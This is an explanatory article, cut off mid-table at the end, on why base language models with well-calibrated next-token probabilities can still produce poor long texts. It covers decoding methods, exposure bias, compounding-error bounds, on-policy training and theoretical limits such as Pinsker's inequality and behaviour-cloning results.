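# Why well-calibrated next-token predictions do not guarantee calibrated long text from base language models

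## Calibration of one token and of a whole text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. The chat assistants that most people use are post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards.

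Base models tend to give accurate next-token probabilities. Among the cases where such a model gives a token a 30 per cent probability, that token comes next about 30 per cent of the time. Yet long texts from the same models can become repetitive, stop resembling human writing, or state falsehoods fluently. Researchers disagree about why, partly because "calibrated" refers to several properties, and a model can have some without the others.

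### How a base model writes

The model's input is a prefix, all the text before the token it has to predict. Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" gets .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text, a program draws one of these words at random, say "all", appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. With the longer prefix, "the" gets .77. This repeats until the program draws a special end token. From the second step on, the prefix contains the model's own output, and nothing distinguishes that output from what a human typed.

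Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule:

p(y1, y2, ..., yT) = p(y1) × p(y2 | y1) × ... × p(yT | y1, ..., yT−1)

In the example, the continuation "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34.

At each position in a human-written training text, the training software computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. In the example, this value is 1.18 bits if the next word is "all" and 3.64 bits if it is "that". The average of these values is the log loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. For a human text that continues "all the", the log loss over the two words is 0.78 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss, here about 1.7.

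Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. It is the average log loss when the word is drawn from the model's own distribution, and for the four words above it is 1.75 bits. Two to the power 1.75 is about 3.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, interpret this number as the count of plausible next words, and put it between 10 and 30 for the strongest models of that time. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy per step of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study when the two differ.

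### From probabilities to words

The model gives a probability distribution over the next token, and decoding is the separate step of picking a token from it. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses this distinction in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. It matters because plain sampling adds no error of its own. Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so by the chain rule it produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model gives that text. Anything wrong with the sampled texts therefore comes from the model's probabilities.

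The other methods alter the distribution first. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1; a τ below 1 favours the likely tokens and a τ above 1 evens things out. Truncation removes low-probability tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. As *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) points out, greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k equal to 1, and plain sampling is top-k sampling with k equal to the size of the vocabulary. Applied to the four words, the methods give these probabilities:

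| Method | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | .57 | .43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.9 | .48 | .36 | .16 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. It tries to find the mode, the single most probable complete text, which greedy decoding can miss. Suppose the most probable word after "all" had probability .5 and the most probable word after "the" had .9. Greedy decoding would choose "all" and end with a pair of probability .22. A beam search holding two candidates would find the pair that starts with "the", which has probability .30.

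Jurafsky and Martin explain why people truncate even though plain sampling is faithful to the model. The vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often enough to produce weird sentences. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) attributes the incoherence of plain sampling to "model error", and Aboulalaâ likewise treats truncation as a repair for a model whose tail is wrong. If that is right, a perfect model would not need truncation. Truncation also rules out some text that a person may well write. For example, "So long and thanks for that" has probability zero and an infinite log loss under the nucleus row of the table. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human documents, and by that measure truncation reduces diversity in exchange for quality.

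### Next-token calibration and the evidence for it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, taken from the statistician Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, on 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast, and so on. Likewise, a language model's next-token predictions are calibrated if, among tokens given probability p, a share p turn out to be the actual next token of real text.

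We can expect a base model's next-token predictions to be well calibrated because training lowers the log loss, and correcting miscalibration lowers it too. Suppose that tokens given a probability of .7 occur only 60 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no prediction, the log loss is about 1.00 bits, and lowering every such .7 to .6 would reduce it to 0.97. Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact for one measure of miscalibration. This measure equals the rate at which the loss changes when the model's high probabilities are rescaled, so it must be zero at a minimum of the loss. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the correction, which is a mild assumption for a large network.

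Calibration is hard to measure on ordinary text because most tokens are rare. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30 per cent of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41 per cent appeared ten times or fewer. One cannot check calibration separately for a word that occurs twice, so the paper's measure pools the whole vocabulary. It sorts the predicted probabilities for every token at every position into bins, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of tokens that actually came next. By this measure, the error of Baichuan-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, fell steadily over successive stages of its training. This is evidence about running text, but it is weak evidence about rare tokens, because the test used ten equal bins and so put every probability below 10 per cent into one of them.

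The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The model answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with one letter, A, B, C or D. OpenAI grouped the letters by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the letters in each group were correct. For the base model, the bars lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, and the report calls the model "highly calibrated". After post-training, the bars for the same questions lie well away from the diagonal. Kalai and colleagues reprint both charts, labelled as before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the field still relies on these charts. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls base models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and cites OpenAI's report for the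 harm post-training does to calibration.

The GPT-4 charts are based on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one of four letters, so the probability of that single token is the probability of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not true of free text. Asked for the capital of France, a model may begin "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the first token then depends on phrasing as well as on the answer, so "Paris" can have a low probability as the first token even if almost every answer the model would give names Paris. The paper's remedy is semantic calibration, which groups sampled answers by meaning. The GPT-4 charts therefore show calibration only for one-token answers, and we can't infer from them whether a model is calibrated over the five hundred tokens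 of an essay.

### Heads or tails

A toy case shows that a model can make calibrated token predictions and still generate bad text. Suppose every real text is a sequence of ten coin tosses, either all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Suppose also that the model gives heads and tails a probability of one half at every step, regardless of the earlier tosses.

This model is calibrated at every token. It gives heads a probability of one half at each position, and heads does come up half the time, because half of all real texts are all heads and the other half are all tails. But almost all the texts it generates are impossible. Plain sampling produces each of the 2^10 = 1,024 rows of ten tosses equally often, and only two of them, or 1 in 512, can occur in reality. For rows of length n the share is 2 in 2^n, which is already below one in half a million at twenty tosses.

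Calibration measures whether predictions with the same probability are right on average. The next toss is certain to be heads after six heads and tails after six tails. The model gives heads a probability of one half in both cases, so the two errors cancel and the average is exactly right.

A model whose conditional probabilities are all exactly right gives each side of the coin probability one half on the first toss, then gives probability 1 to a repeat of that result. Both models are calibrated on next tokens, but this one produces only the two real texts, each half the time. The same reasoning applies to any text of any length. If every factor in the chain rule equals the true conditional probability, their product equals the true probability of the text.

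Log loss does distinguish the two models. The fifty-fifty model's loss is 1 bit at each of the ten tosses. The exact model's loss is 1 bit at the first toss and zero afterwards, an average of 0.1 bits per toss. The difference over the whole row is 9 bits, which means the exact model gives the row 2^9, or 512, times the probability that the fifty-fifty model does. Entropy calibration, like next-token calibration, does not detect the fault. The fifty-fifty model's entropy on its own rows is also 1 bit per toss, the same as its log loss.

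Even a model that uses its prefix has some limit on what it can take into account, and it can be calibrated while missing whatever lies beyond that limit. Kalai and colleagues give an example from the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. In their example, the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" are equally common. A trigram model must choose between "her" and "his" based only on "out of". If it gives each word a probability of one half, it is calibrated but wrong half the time, and no other setting of its parameters does better. This is misspecification, which means that the model cannot represent the true distribution. Aboulalaâ holds that language models are generally misspecified, so even ideal training produces only the closest approximation the model can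 represent.

Calibration is a weaker property than exactness, and real base models are at best calibrated. The dispute is about what the remaining error does to a long text. The coin example shows why good scores on human text cannot settle it. Suppose that a much better model gives .99 to a repeat of the previous toss. On real rows it is off by one percentage point after the first toss, which a calibration chart would hardly show. In a row of a hundred tosses, plain sampling will still slip at least once about 63 per cent of the time. Suppose an early slip produces a row that begins with three heads and a tail. No real text starts like that, so the training data never penalised any prediction for what follows. One model might go on copying the last toss, so that the row switches once from heads to tails. Another might predict fifty-fifty from then on, so that the rest of the row is random.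 These two models agree on every prefix that occurs in real text, so they have the same log loss and the same calibration there, but they write very different rows.

Braverman and colleagues describe a language model of the second kind in their proofs. It samples words from the true distribution, but at each word of a T-word text it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to words picked uniformly at random. With T at 1,000, the model looks excellent one word at a time, but nearly two thirds of its thousand-word texts switch to random words before the end. The construction proves that a model can behave this way, but experiments on generated text are needed to tell whether actual base models do, or whether they behave more like the coin model that carries on after its slip.

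### Three questions under one word

When someone calls a model miscalibrated, they may have any of three complaints in mind.

One question is about resemblance, meaning whether the model's texts, taken together, have the same statistics as human texts. The fifty-fifty coin model fails this test and the exact model passes. The question makes sense only for a collection of texts, because a single odd row or essay might be one that people also write occasionally.

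Calibration can also be measured on a model's answers. If we ask the same question many times and 70 per cent of the samples agree, that answer should be right in 70 per cent of such cases. A model can meet this standard and still be nearly useless. Suppose it has to state the birthdays of people who appear nowhere in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a confidence of 1 in 365 and is right about 1 time in 365, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if we sample one answer per person, about 364 out of 365 answers will be false, and each can be a fluent sentence with a definite date in it.

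Nothing in base-model training directly addresses whether a particular claim is true. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training algorithm has no way to enforce truth, and Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct". Even an exact model of human text would repeat human errors. If one writer in ten gets a date wrong, the model would also get it wrong one time in ten, and it would be a worse model of human text if it made the error less often. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, post-training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy, so a post-trained model may give more correct answers than its base model while its probabilities are a poorer guide to which answers are correct.

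## The view that errors compound because the model reads its own output

A base model trains on prefixes that people wrote, but when it generates text, it reads more and more of its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many blame it for the faults of long generated texts. On this account, an early error leaves the model with a prefix unlike any in its training data. Its next predictions are then worse, which makes another error more likely and moves the prefix even further from the training data. As the coin example showed, good calibration on human text does not rule this out.

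In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made this argument about recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a running summary of the text from one step to the next. They warned that early mistakes can grow quickly because such mistakes may take the network into "a part of the state space it has never seen". The term "exposure bias" comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) wrote that after an unlikely prefix, the model struggles to recover and starts to produce a seemingly random string of symbols.

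In an early speech experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a recurrent network labelled each short slice of a recording with one of 180 speech states, using the audio and the preceding label. It got 15.0 per cent of slices wrong when given the correct preceding labels and 46.0 per cent wrong when it had to use its own. A second network, trained only on its own labels, got 34.6 and 35.8 per cent wrong on the same two tests. The first network was therefore better at predicting the next label from correct ones, but worse at the real task, where no correct labels are supplied. The same label often holds for several slices in a row, and the researchers suspected that the first network had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the audio. The experiment shows that a model can do well on correct prefixes and badly on its own. But ordinary prose is much less repetitive than these labels,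 so we can't infer much about text from the size of the gap.

### Generation as imitation

Robotics researchers had already worked out how badly errors can compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn by copying an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. A good driver seldom strays to the edge of the track, so recordings of the expert's driving contain few examples of how to get back.

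*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to text, treating the prefix as the situation, the next token as the action, and human writers as the expert. Ordinary training on human-written prefixes, called teacher forcing, is then a form of behaviour cloning.

Suppose a model writes a text of T steps, and let e be its average error rate per step on human prefixes. If an error doesn't change the chance of later errors, the model errs at the same rate on its own prefixes, and the expected number of errors is T·e. With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the model is expected to make one error.

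Now suppose that an error ruins everything after it. The probability that the first error falls at step t is at most the error rate at that step, e_t, and such an error spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up the steps gives

expected cost ≤ e_1 × T + e_2 × (T − 1) + ... + e_T × 1

If the error rate e is the same at every step, the right-hand side is e × T(T + 1)/2, or about 500 spoiled steps. The expected number of spoiled steps reaches that figure only if no text would meet more than one error. If each step instead carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of error, some texts would meet several errors and others none, and the expected number is about 368.

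The published bound is T²·e, twice as large, because e is only an average. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, which then has an error rate of T·e, and each error spoils all T steps. With the numbers above, the bound is 1,000 steps, which is the whole text. The bound's growth with length matters more than its size. A text ten times as long has ten times as many spoiled steps if each error affects only its own step, but can have up to a hundred times as many if errors also spoil later steps.

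Errors need not be permanent to compound. In the coin example, where the model copies the previous toss with probability .999, one failure to copy makes the following tosses wrong until a second failure makes them right again. Ross and colleagues quote an exact formula that fits this case, from a sequence-prediction example Kääriäinen published in 2006. By that formula, about 284 of 1,000 tosses are expected to be wrong.

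Mistakes add less cost when an expert who took over afterward could soon recover. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong action adds at most u to the later cost when an expert takes over, the total extra cost over T steps is at most u·T·e, which grows only in proportion to length. But e is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and training on human text does not directly control that rate.

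The T²·e bound assumes that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and that the training loss is at least as large as the error rate it stands for. For text, Arora and colleagues use a different per-step loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability for a token and the model's, averaged over the tokens the expert might choose. This loss is zero when the two distributions match, but it has no upper limit. If the expert gives two words a probability of .5 each and the model gives them .9999 and .0001, the loss at that step is 5.6 bits. The total loss on a derailed text can therefore exceed T²·e. It can also fall below T·e, since nothing guarantees that the model does at least as badly on its own prefixes as on human ones. The two bounds are useful reference points for text, but they are not proven limits.

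### Measuring accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. Since nobody knows the true distribution of human text, they used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, in place of the expert. They added up the log-ratio loss along the generated texts and compared the total with the loss the model would have accumulated at its average rate on human prefixes. The excess error is the percentage by which the total exceeds that baseline.

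| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | .81 |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | .90 |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.94 | 49% | .22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | .19 |
| Top-k with k = 100 | 35% | .17 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | .16 |
| Human text | – | .03 |

The excess grew roughly linearly with length, and Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing near-quadratically. They also found that log loss on human text had a correlation of .9997 with the average error per step, but only .40 with the error on generated text. The first correlation was bound to be high because the two quantities are the same up to a constant. The second supports their main point, that a good log loss does not guarantee good long texts.

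GPT-2's errors did accumulate in this experiment, but "near-quadratic" makes the effect sound larger than it was. At 500 steps, the worst-case line, T²·e, is 500 times as high as the T·e line, while the measured totals were only 1.25 to 1.7 times as high. If the excess for plain sampling rises steadily to 39 per cent at full length, doubling a text from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies its accumulated error by about 2.3, whereas purely quadratic growth would multiply it by 4.

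It is also unclear how well excess error measures text quality. Sampling at temperature 1.2 gives unlikely tokens more probability than the model assigns them, yet it had the lowest excess error. The paper's sample completion at that temperature, about a naval blockade in the American Civil War, is fluent but describes an invented event, "General Grant's arrest at the Battle of Camp Amish". And because all the methods used the same model, the poor results of greedy decoding and beam search could be explained equally well by their search for the most probable text.

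The weakest part of the experiment is the judging model, another GPT-2 that learned from human prefixes. If exposure bias is real, the judge's predictions should also get worse on strange prefixes, so the widening gap between the two models may partly reflect the judge's own mistakes. Recent work on distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher, suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a teacher's next-token predictions on its own reasoning with its predictions on a student's reasoning, and found that the two sets of predictions diverged more as the texts got longer. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all post-trained models. Some of this divergence is harmless, since different texts have different likely next words.

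*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives stronger evidence for the mechanism behind exposure bias. A post-trained teacher had to finish mathematics solutions that a weaker student had begun. As the student's part got longer, the teacher's success rate dropped quickly towards the student's own. Because even a capable model did worse after a poor prefix, experiments that treat a model as the expert on such prefixes are less reliable. A judging model thrown off by the prefix may report faults that are not there, and one closely related to the model under test may share its faults and miss them.

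### LeCun's formula

The best-known pessimistic argument about long texts assumes that each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, so the probability that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, this is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the argument to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

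The formula (1 − e)^n treats errors as independent, so it does not describe compounding, though people often cite it as an example. Under the formula, the thousandth token is as likely to be wrong as the first, whatever happened in between. The chance of success falls with length because one wrong token counts as failure of the whole text. With an error rate of e = 0.001 per token and 1,000 tokens, we expect one error, and the chance of having none is 37 per cent. How serious that is depends on how one wrong token affects the rest of the text.

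Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are not independent. A model that makes a wrong claim tends to continue in agreement with it, so errors cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless texts more common. Suppose that 1 per cent of tokens are wrong but that wrong tokens come in runs of ten. A run then starts about once in a thousand tokens, and about 90 per cent of 100-token texts have no errors. Compounding produces such runs, so if errors do compound, the formula underestimates the share of flawless texts.

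This objection holds only if e is the average error rate. If e is the chance of an error at each step given that every earlier step was correct, the formula requires e to be constant but doesn't require errors to be independent. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) defines its error rates this way.

Another objection is that few tokens are decisive. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and propose a formula with two error rates:

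P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate on all the others, is close to zero. But concentrating the errors on a few tokens does not by itself make a flawless text more likely. If a 100-token text has one expected error and all the risk falls on nine key tokens, each of them has an error rate of about 11 per cent, and the chance of a flawless text is 35 per cent, slightly worse than LeCun's 37. The two-rate formula gives long texts a better chance only if k grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. *The Architecture of Errors* re-examines published cases of steep decline and finds that they follow the structure of the task, such as the number of facts involved, more than the number of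 tokens. It concedes that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of hard decisions grows with the task.

The formula also treats every error as permanent, although a model can write a wrong intermediate result, correct it, and still reach the right answer. Arbuzov and colleagues call such correction routine but don't report how often it happens. Arora and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments that found some capacity for self-recovery in language models.

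*Beyond Exponential Decay* also wrongly treats a result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as incompatible with independent errors. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points. Voting can raise accuracy even when errors are independent. If 37 of 100 samples are right and the other 63 are scattered over many different wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote.

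### Training on the model's own text

If the trouble is that models never train on their own output, one remedy is scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed. At each training step, a random draw decides whether the network receives the true previous token or one it generated itself. Training starts with only true tokens and gradually uses more of the network's own. On image captions, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. A control that substituted random words from the vocabulary scored 29.2, so noise in the prefix accounts for perhaps 0.4 points of the 1.8-point gain. The other 1.4 may come from training on the network's own mistakes. But a combination of ten ordinary networks, none of which had trained on its own output, scored 30.7.

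Scheduled sampling has a basic flaw, because the target is still the next word of the human text even when the model's own words have changed the prefix. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human text is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again.

Huszár proved that even with unlimited data, scheduled sampling does not lead to the true distribution. Suppose that real texts consist of two coin tosses that always match. If the model's own toss replaces the first one, the target is still the real second toss, which is unrelated to the toss in the prefix, so the best prediction is one half whatever the prefix. If half the prefixes are real and half are the model's own, the best prediction for a repeat is .75, when the true probability is 1. As the share of real prefixes falls to zero, training leads to the fifty-fifty coin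 model, which ignores its prefix. The speech experiment fits this analysis. Its networks had audio as input, which a model that writes free text lacks, and Bengio and colleagues say that the network trained only on its own labels succeeded because it effectively ignored them and used the audio.

Huszár thought the training objective was a better explanation than exposure bias. Log loss penalises a model heavily for missing anything that people write, but less for giving some probability to things that nobody writes. On this view, a model that cannot represent the true distribution will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes produce nonsense, even without exposure bias.

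Later methods avoid the misaligned target. Ranzato and colleagues let the model write a growing part of each sequence and rewarded the whole sequence for its overlap with a human reference. Ross and colleagues had the learner act, asked an expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, and retrained on all the data. People can't feasibly do this for every prefix a language model writes, so on-policy distillation uses a teacher model as the expert. The student writes text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token of that text.

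*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from on-policy training in post-trained models compressed to fewer than three bits per weight. After ordinary distillation on fixed texts, the compressed models did well on short questions but badly on long derivations. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, ended 70 per cent of its answers to a set of mathematics problems in repetitive loops, compared with 12 per cent before compression. On-policy training reduced this to 17 per cent. After equal numbers of training steps, a compressed Qwen3-1.7B solved 45.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems with on-policy training and 23.2 per cent with further teacher forcing. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, tripling the amount of teacher forcing did not close the gap.

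These results show that training on a model's own text can help a great deal, but not that exposure bias caused the original failure. The on-policy models differed from the others in the source of their prefixes, but they were also rewarded for correct answers and trained with a loss that penalises a student more heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Some of the improvement was probably new skill, since the compressed Qwen3-0.6B scored higher on school mathematics than the uncompressed original.

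A model can also improve in the same way without training on its own text. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small GPT-2 on fixed instruction data to match its teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. The student's measured exposure bias fell, and its average score for overlap with reference answers was 21.12, compared with 17.20 for standard distillation and 21.32 for a leading on-policy method. A better student may simply make fewer errors of every kind, including those that start a decline.

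*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses no teacher. The model writes several short continuations of a human text, and a frozen copy of the original model turns each one into a list of numerical features. Training rewards continuations whose features resemble those of the human continuation and penalises continuations that are too similar to one another. The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with programming data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mismatch between the features of generated and human text grew with length. Energy-based fine-tuning reduced the mismatch at every length they measured, although training used continuations of only eight tokens.

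Training the model on its own output also achieved a lower log loss on human text than ordinary fine-tuning did. The model therefore predicted better from human prefixes too, and exposure bias cannot explain that part of the gain. Jelassi and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own output too but rewards only code that passes tests. That model got better at writing working programs, but its mismatch with human text was worse than before training.

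## The view that next-token training need not make errors compound

A model that predicts human text well seldom produces a strange prefix, and its log loss limits how often it can. This weakens the argument that errors compound, which is about what a model does after such a prefix.

The limit follows from the chain rule. If we add up Arora and colleagues' log-ratio loss along human texts instead of generated ones, the total is on average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of whole texts and the model's:

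D(whole text) = D(token 1) + D(token 2) + ... + D(token T)

The equation is exact. If the average divergence stays at 0.001 nats per token, the total grows in proportion to length, from 0.2 nats over 200 tokens to 2 nats over 2,000. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

Log loss equals this divergence per token plus the entropy of human text. Training cannot change that entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence per token by the same amount. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that the model distribution in this divergence is exactly the one the model samples from. Training therefore brings the distribution of the model's own texts closer to that of human text, even though it uses human prefixes. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, likewise argues that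 the use of human prefixes in training simply follows from maximum likelihood and the chain rule.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on generated text. It uses total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any property a text can have, such as being repetitive. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. The inequality is

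total variation ≤ √(D/2)

If the KL divergence is 0.001 nats per token, the total variation distance between human and model texts is at most √0.1, or about 0.32, after 200 tokens. If 5 per cent of human texts of that length have a particular fault, at most 37 per cent of the model's texts have it. At 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance between any two distributions, so it no longer limits how often the model's texts have the fault.

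The inequality holds however the model behaves after a prefix unlike real text. In the coin example, a row becomes impossible at its first wrong toss, and the prefix before that toss could still have come from the real coin. The row stays impossible whatever follows, so its full probability is included in the total variation distance. For the model that repeats the previous toss with probability .99, the divergence over a hundred tosses is about 1 nat, which limits the share of impossible rows to at most 71 per cent. The true share is 63 per cent, so the bound is fairly tight here.

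Pinsker's inequality limits how many texts go wrong, but not how many tokens are affected in each one. If most faulty texts go wrong early and never recover, the number of affected tokens can still grow with the square of the length, so the inequality is compatible with the T²·e bound.

A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is also very low. He and colleagues report that the same network reached a perplexity of 24.02 on Wikitext-103 when trained on all the data and 27.81 when trained on half. The human text has the same entropy in both cases, so the half-data model's divergence must be at least the difference in log loss, about 0.15 nats per word. At that rate, Pinsker's bound reaches 1 after 14 words.

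### Learning from whole texts

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a stronger result for behaviour cloning with log loss, which includes next-token training. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q:

H²(p, q) = the sum over all texts of (√p(text) − √q(text))²

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no text in common. Total variation is never more than the Hellinger distance, so a small Hellinger distance also limits the share of faulty texts. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Hellinger distance stays finite when the model gives probability zero to a text that people write.

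Suppose that training chooses from a finite class of models, one of which is exactly the true distribution. It picks the model with the lowest log loss on n texts, drawn independently from the true distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H² ≤ 2 log(|class|/δ) / n

where |class| is the number of models in the class. The length of the texts does not appear.

The proof uses the fact that the model with the lowest log loss is the one that gives the n training texts the highest probability. A wrong model can therefore be chosen only if it gives them at least as high a probability as the true model does. For a single text, the square root of the ratio of the wrong model's probability to the true one averages 1 − H²/2 over real texts, by the definition of H². For n independent texts the averages multiply, and the product is at most e^(−n·H²/2), which also bounds the chance that the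 wrong model is chosen. With H² = 0.1 and 100 training texts, that chance is below 0.7 per cent. Multiplying the exponential bound by the number of models in the class and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula. The formula does not depend on text length because each text counts as one draw, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand.

The result applies to any score between 0 and 1 for a whole text, such as a coherence score. The average score of generated texts falls short of the average for real texts by at most the Hellinger distance, so with H² = 0.01 the shortfall is at most 0.1. If we score each token and add up the scores, the total shortfall can grow with length, but the shortfall per token has the same limit.

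This is consistent with the T²·e bound because the two results hold different things fixed. The T²·e bound assumes the same error rate per token regardless of text length. Foster and colleagues fix the number of training texts, so longer texts supply more tokens to learn from. If we instead fix the number of training tokens, doubling the length of the texts halves their number and doubles the bound on H².

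The class must also stay the same size as texts get longer. This assumption is reasonable for a transformer, the usual design of current language models, because it applies the same parameters at every position. If each position had its own parameters, the logarithm of the class size would grow in proportion to length, and so would the bound.

The formula requires far more training texts than is practical. For a network with 117 million parameters, the size of the GPT-2 that Arora and colleagues tested, and 16 bits per parameter, it requires about 26 billion texts to guarantee H² ≤ 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that next-token training does not inevitably make errors compound, but it guarantees very little about any actual model.

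In Foster and colleagues' experiments, errors rose with length in the one test that resembles language. A small GPT-2 learned to close three kinds of brackets in the right order by copying another network of the same design, so the model class contained the true distribution. With the number of training texts fixed, its shortfall in valid sequences grew as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer sequences require a more complex network. They report as evidence that the weights of the copied network also grew with length, though weight size is only a rough measure of complexity. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where a longer run is not a harder task, the shortfall did not grow significantly between 50 and 500 steps. Long prose is probably more like the brackets, because a longer essay has more to keep consistent.

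### When no model in the class is right

The theorem assumes that one model in the class is exactly right, which is implausible for human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, without this assumption, log-loss training can choose a much worse model over a good one, and the ratio between the two models' errors can grow in proportion to text length.

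In a numerical example adapted from their proof, each prompt calls for a sequence of 100 coin tosses, and the class contains only two models, neither exactly right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare prompts (0.1% of all), which call for all tails | Fair coin at every toss | Always right |
| Common prompts (20%), which call for all heads | Always right | First toss wrong 20% of the time, the rest right |
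| Other prompts, which call for all heads | Always right | Always right |
| Average log loss per row | 0.100 bits | 0.064 bits |
| Share of rows with an error | 0.1% | 4% |

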